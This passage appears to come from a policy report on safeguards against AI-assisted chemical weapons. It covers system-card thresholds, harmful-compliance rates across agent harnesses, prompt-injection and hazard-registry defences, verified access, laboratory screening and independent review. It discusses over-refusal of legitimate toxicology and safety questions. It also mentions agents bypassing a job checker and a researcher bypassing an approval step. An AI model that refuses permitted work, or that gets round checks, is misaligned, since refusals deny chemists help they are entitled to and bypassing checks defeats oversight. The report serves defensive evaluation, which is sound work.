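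Mythos 5.2 still did not trigger the threshold for new weapons in November, according to *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi's commentary on the model's system card (the safety report that a developer publishes with a model). The card describes an exercise in which participants worked with the model on two scenarios, one about viruses that infect bacteria and one about rare-earth elements. In the rare-earth scenario, 14 of 16 participants said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. However, no report has yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model was very good at literature review and computational analysis, but it misjudged which ideas were new and which technical details mattered.

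Critics object more to the method than to the conclusion. Thezvi agrees that the model falls short of CB-2 but wants Anthropic to say in advance what result would cross the threshold. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside critique, recommends new tests, more trials with human participants and independent risk assessments. Both criticisms matter because the thresholds rest on expert judgement. The thresholds also cover chemical and biological weapons together, so readers cannot work out the chemical risk alone.

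OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model is much better than GPT-5.6 Sol at resisting attempts to get around its refusals. The test used a fixed set of hostile prompts covering biology, violence and cybersecurity, so the result is only indirect evidence about chemistry.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, examined the model behind Mythos 5.2 before its release, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). The article gives no chemistry result from that test. The Department for Energy Security & Net Zero's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*, delivered in November 2026, says that AI could change the nature and prevalence of the chemical threat. It names Russia as the gravest threat to the ban on chemical weapons,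 so the British government's most urgent concern is a state with its own experts.

Cassandra Simmons-Brown, an American defence official, said at a conference in London that advanced AI, automated chemistry, 3D printing and drones together are "rapidly lowering traditional barriers" to chemical weapons, according to The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *International Experts Convene In London To Tackle Evolving Chemical Weapons Threats*. The quoted remarks include no measurements to support this.

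Developers and governments therefore agree on the direction of the change but not its size. Anthropic's thresholds describe what a model could help someone do if they tried and the safeguards failed. None of the judgements above is an estimate of how likely an attack is.

### The same model in five harnesses

Much of the protection depends on models refusing harmful requests, and companies usually test this on the model alone. In *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?*, Lee, Sriram and Erichson (2026) tested whether models still refuse such requests when someone builds a scientific agent around them. They put four OpenAI models into five existing harnesses (the software and instructions around a model) and sent every combination the same 50 harmful chemistry requests.

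They measured harmful compliance, the share of harmful requests that receive a substantive answer. They sent each plain request three times and counted it as compliance if at least one answer was harmful.

| Model | Harmful compliance without a harness | Lowest in any harness | Highest in any harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 2% | 2% | 72% |
| GPT-5.5 | 4% | 4% | 50% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 10% | 8% | 28% |
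| GPT-6-Luna | 4% | 2% | 4% |

GPT-5.2 on its own complied with one of the 50 requests. In three of the harnesses it complied with 10 (20%), 12 (24%) and 36 (72%), and in the other two with one and two. Counting every attempt separately gives lower rates but the same pattern, from 1.3% for the model on its own to about 15, 16 and 50% in those three harnesses. The requests were worded the same throughout, so the harness caused the differences.

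Harmful compliance hardly changed for GPT-6-Luna. That is encouraging, but two requests out of 50 are compatible with a true rate from about 0.5% to 14%. Attacks that adapt to the model's replies raised harmful compliance in nearly every combination of model and harness, including every one with GPT-6-Luna.

A model can also give few harmful answers without refusing reliably. GPT-6-Luna on its own explicitly refused only 46% of the plain requests, although under 3% of its answers counted as harmful. The remaining answers may have been harmless, incomplete or wrong. Lee and colleagues warn that technical mistakes are unlikely to remain a safeguard as models improve.

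The study does not show how dangerous the harmful answers were. GPT-5.5 graded them all, and no expert checked whether the chemistry was correct. The harness with 72% compliance also reduced GPT-5.2's score on 50 difficult science questions from 62% to 28%, so it may have produced many answers that would not work.

More worryingly, another harness raised the science score to 68% and harmful compliance to 20%. A third raised the science score to 76% but left harmful compliance at 2%. A harness can therefore make a model more capable without weakening its refusals, though Lee and colleagues do not know which design choices achieve this. Switching off the tools or the memory in two of the harnesses made little difference.

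A group that runs an agent should therefore test the complete agent and not rely on the developer's results for the model. Lee and colleagues recommend repeating the test whenever the model, instructions, tools or control software change. Also testing the model without the harness shows whether the model already had a given weakness.

### Refusals and filters at the model provider

A provider can stop a harmful request before the agent produces anything dangerous. The model may refuse, or separate software, usually called a classifier, may block the request or the answer. Both safeguards apply to everyone who uses the hosted model, whatever harness they have built.

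Anthropic sells one model in two forms, Fable and Mythos. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that Fable has strong safeguards for biology and cybersecurity, which allow the company to offer it to everyone. Help Net Security reports that when Fable blocks a biology request, an older model, Claude Opus 5, answers instead. A legitimate user then gets a weaker answer rather than none. Neither source describes a separate filter for chemistry, though questions about how chemicals affect the body may overlap with biology questions.

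OpenAI has trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse a wider range of requests from users the company has flagged as potentially high risk. This avoids imposing the strictest limits on everyone, but it depends on the company identifying the right users.

Filters rely mostly on the wording of a request. A chemist may ask how toxic a by-product is to protect patients, and someone else may ask the same question to harm people. A provider's filters also do not cover models that users run on their own computers. The OPCW's advisers are particularly concerned about synthesis-planning tools, both open-source and proprietary, that anyone can use without verification.

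### Checks on tools and proposed molecules

Developers can add checks between an agent's model and its tools, or between the agent and the user. *ChemMat-AgentSafetyBench* (Yao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) compared six such defences in a simulated research workflow, using four models and tasks aimed at known hazards. A run counted as a failure if the agent released a complete hazardous procedure.

Four of the defences come from general agent security and protect against hostile text that reaches the agent through documents, tool results or its memory. Such text can affect an agent even when its user is honest. The other two look for hazardous substances, either by comparing substances with a registry of known hazards or by checking the candidates the agent selects.

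| Defence | Failures without it | Failures with it | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marking outside text as data, not instructions | 25.9% | 22.5% | 13% |
| Repeating the user's original task at every turn | 25.9% | 20.4% | 21% |
| Detecting planted instructions | 25.9% | 19.1% | 26% |
| Removing tools that the task does not need | 24.6% | 15.0% | 39% |
| Checking selected candidates | 25.6% | 11.0% | 57% |
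| Registry of known hazards | 25.6% | 9.2% | 64% |

The two chemical checks worked best, probably because they examine the substance itself. Rewording a request or hiding an instruction in a document does not change the final substance. The first four rows cover only attacks that the defences in those rows can observe, so the comparison with the last two rows is approximate.

The benefit also depended on the model. The registry prevented 85% of the failures with one model but only 37% with another. Builders who add a registry therefore still have to measure how well it works in their own agent.

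These results are probably close to the best case for a registry, because every task in the test involved a known hazard. A registry would not contain new molecules like those that made the 2022 experiment alarming. Software that predicts toxicity could cover new molecules, but it would also flag many harmless ones. Yao and colleagues did not test whether the procedures would work in a laboratory, and the four models they used are older than today's leading ones, so the failure rates may be out of date.

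The location of a check matters as much as its accuracy. If the check runs on the user's own computer, a malicious user can delete it. It has to run on a server that the user does not control, and the tools have to reject any request that has not passed it. Otherwise the check can be bypassed, as in *ASCEND*, where agents got around the job checker by submitting jobs directly.

### Verified access to specialist models

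A provider can also decide who gets access to a capable model. Organisations that do biomedical research can apply for access to Mythos through Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program. The OPCW's advisers suggest that companies selling synthesis-planning tools could similarly check a user's identity and, where appropriate, their employer and purpose before giving them access to the most advanced functions.

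Verification tells the provider who is asking, information that a filter lacks. If the provider knows that the user is a toxicology laboratory, it can answer questions that would be suspicious from an anonymous account. The provider can also link unusual behaviour to a person, which may deter some misuse.

It works less well against a trusted employee with bad intentions or someone who has taken over a legitimate account. The provider should therefore keep records and look for unusual activity after granting access. The advisers recommend that the OPCW develop a list of warning signs, such as unusual query patterns or work on controlled chemicals without a legitimate context. They note that misuse can also result from ignorance or error, so a warning sign is a reason to ask questions and does not prove intent.

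Access rules also affect who can do research. Students, small firms and universities in poorer countries may find it harder to document their purpose than a large company usually does. Anthropic describes its programme in terms of biomedical research, so chemists in other fields may not know whether they qualify. No study discussed here measures how many legitimate applicants such programmes turn away or how many malicious ones they stop.

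### Screening by suppliers and remote laboratories

Making a substance requires materials and a place to work, so suppliers and laboratories can stop a dangerous project even if every safeguard on the language model has failed. They can do this whether the plan came from an agent, a textbook or a chemist.

A remote laboratory, often called a cloud laboratory, runs experiments for paying customers who send instructions over the internet. The OPCW's advisers cite a count of 15 organisations offering this service. These laboratories create a gap in existing controls, which rely partly on monitoring who buys chemicals and equipment. Their customers may buy neither, because the laboratory already has them.

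However, a remote laboratory receives the complete procedure and can work out what it would produce, whereas a supplier knows only what a customer has ordered. The advisers discuss measures such as checking customers, comparing requests with lists of controlled chemicals, controlling who can submit jobs and keeping records. They also report that exports become harder to control, because a remote experiment can transfer both material and technical knowledge across borders.

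The advisers want the OPCW to keep a list of companies that offer AI tools for planning syntheses and to talk to these companies about the treaty. They present many of these measures as possibilities, and parts of the underlying analysis come from biology. Their report does not measure how many dangerous orders the existing screening catches.

A second check adds little if it misses the same substances as the first. If an agent's host already checks substances against a registry of known hazards, a laboratory therefore gains more from having a chemist examine what a procedure would produce than from searching the same registry again.

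| Safeguard | What it can examine | Who controls it | Evidence of its effect | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model refusal and filters | the request and the answer | model provider | harmful compliance of 2 to 72%, depending on model and harness | cannot see the purpose; absent from models that users run themselves |
| Checks on tools and molecules | each action and proposed substance | whoever hosts the agent | failures cut by 13 to 64% | new substances; users who can remove the check |
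| Verified access | identity, employer and purpose | provider of the model or tool | none measured | insiders and stolen accounts |
| Supplier and laboratory screening | orders, procedures and customers | supplier or laboratory | none measured | uneven practice; incomplete lists |

The first two safeguards have the most data because researchers can easily test them on a computer. The last two may well matter more because they control physical access, but judgments of how well they work rest mostly on reasoning.

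### The cost to legitimate chemists

Chemists routinely ask about dangerous substances, often for safety reasons. A manufacturer has to predict whether an impurity damages DNA, and a laboratory has to know which wastes release toxic gas when mixed. An agent that refuses such questions may cause the kind of accident that the safeguards in the previous section are meant to prevent.

Anthropic has relaxed its filters twice in recent months. In August 2026, it made Claude Fable 5 block about 85% fewer biology requests to reduce false alarms (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*). The filters still blocked work that could be used for both good and harm, including toxicology. In early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked about 40% fewer biology requests than Fable 5.1. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before.

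If that is right, many of the earlier blocks served no purpose. But these numbers are reductions in all blocks, so they do not show what share of the remaining ones are mistakes. They also concern biology, and Anthropic's figures include none for chemistry, so a chemist cannot tell from them how often an ordinary request will be blocked.

OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra is less likely than its predecessors to refuse harmless requests or add unnecessary warnings. This result covers sensitive topics in general and does not separate out chemistry.

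Yao and colleagues came closest to measuring how often safeguards block legitimate work by chemistry agents. They gave five existing agent setups harmless versions of their tasks, and the agents refused only 2 of 816 on safety grounds. However, the agents completed only a third of the harmless tasks, mostly because of limited abilities or technical problems, so some may have failed before they could refuse. The study did not report how often the two most effective defences, the registry and the candidate check, stop legitimate work.

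Even a very low rate of false refusals affects many people, because malicious users are rare. One of the agents refused 51 of 240 harmful tasks (21%) and 1 of 240 harmless ones (0.4%). If a service with those rates received a million requests, ten of them malicious, it would refuse about two of the malicious requests and about 4,200 legitimate ones. A refusal would therefore be very weak evidence that the user was malicious.

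A provider should therefore make a refusal easy to resolve. It can offer safety information without a procedure, pass the request to a more restricted model, or let the chemist explain the request's purpose to a person. Chemists can help by recording legitimate requests that an agent has refused and including them in their tests, because a safeguard that blocks too much routine work gives users a reason to switch to a tool without safeguards.

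### Why review by the user does not stop misuse

In most of the agents described earlier, the person who requests a plan also approves it. This helps catch mistakes, because an honest user wants a correct result, but it does not prevent deliberate misuse. A malicious user will approve a dangerous plan because they intend harm, and may even use the review to correct the agent's errors.

The same applies to limits that the user can change. The researcher who bypassed the approval step in Liu and colleagues' experiment had good intentions, but a malicious user could have bypassed it too.

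Review can stop misuse only if the reviewer is independent of the user and has the authority to refuse. In a university, this could be a safety officer who approves new types of experiment. At a remote laboratory, it could be a staff chemist who sees the whole procedure before the robot starts. The reviewer needs the original instructions and the agent's records, stored where the user cannot edit them, because a user who is hiding something may write a misleading summary.

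Independent review takes time, so it depends on accurate screening. Suppose a remote laboratory receives 5,000 jobs a month and a chemist needs half an hour to review each job the software flags. The reviews take 25 hours a month if the software flags 1% of the jobs, but 250 hours if it flags 10%. That is more than one person can do in a month, and the laboratory will be tempted to approve jobs without reading them properly.
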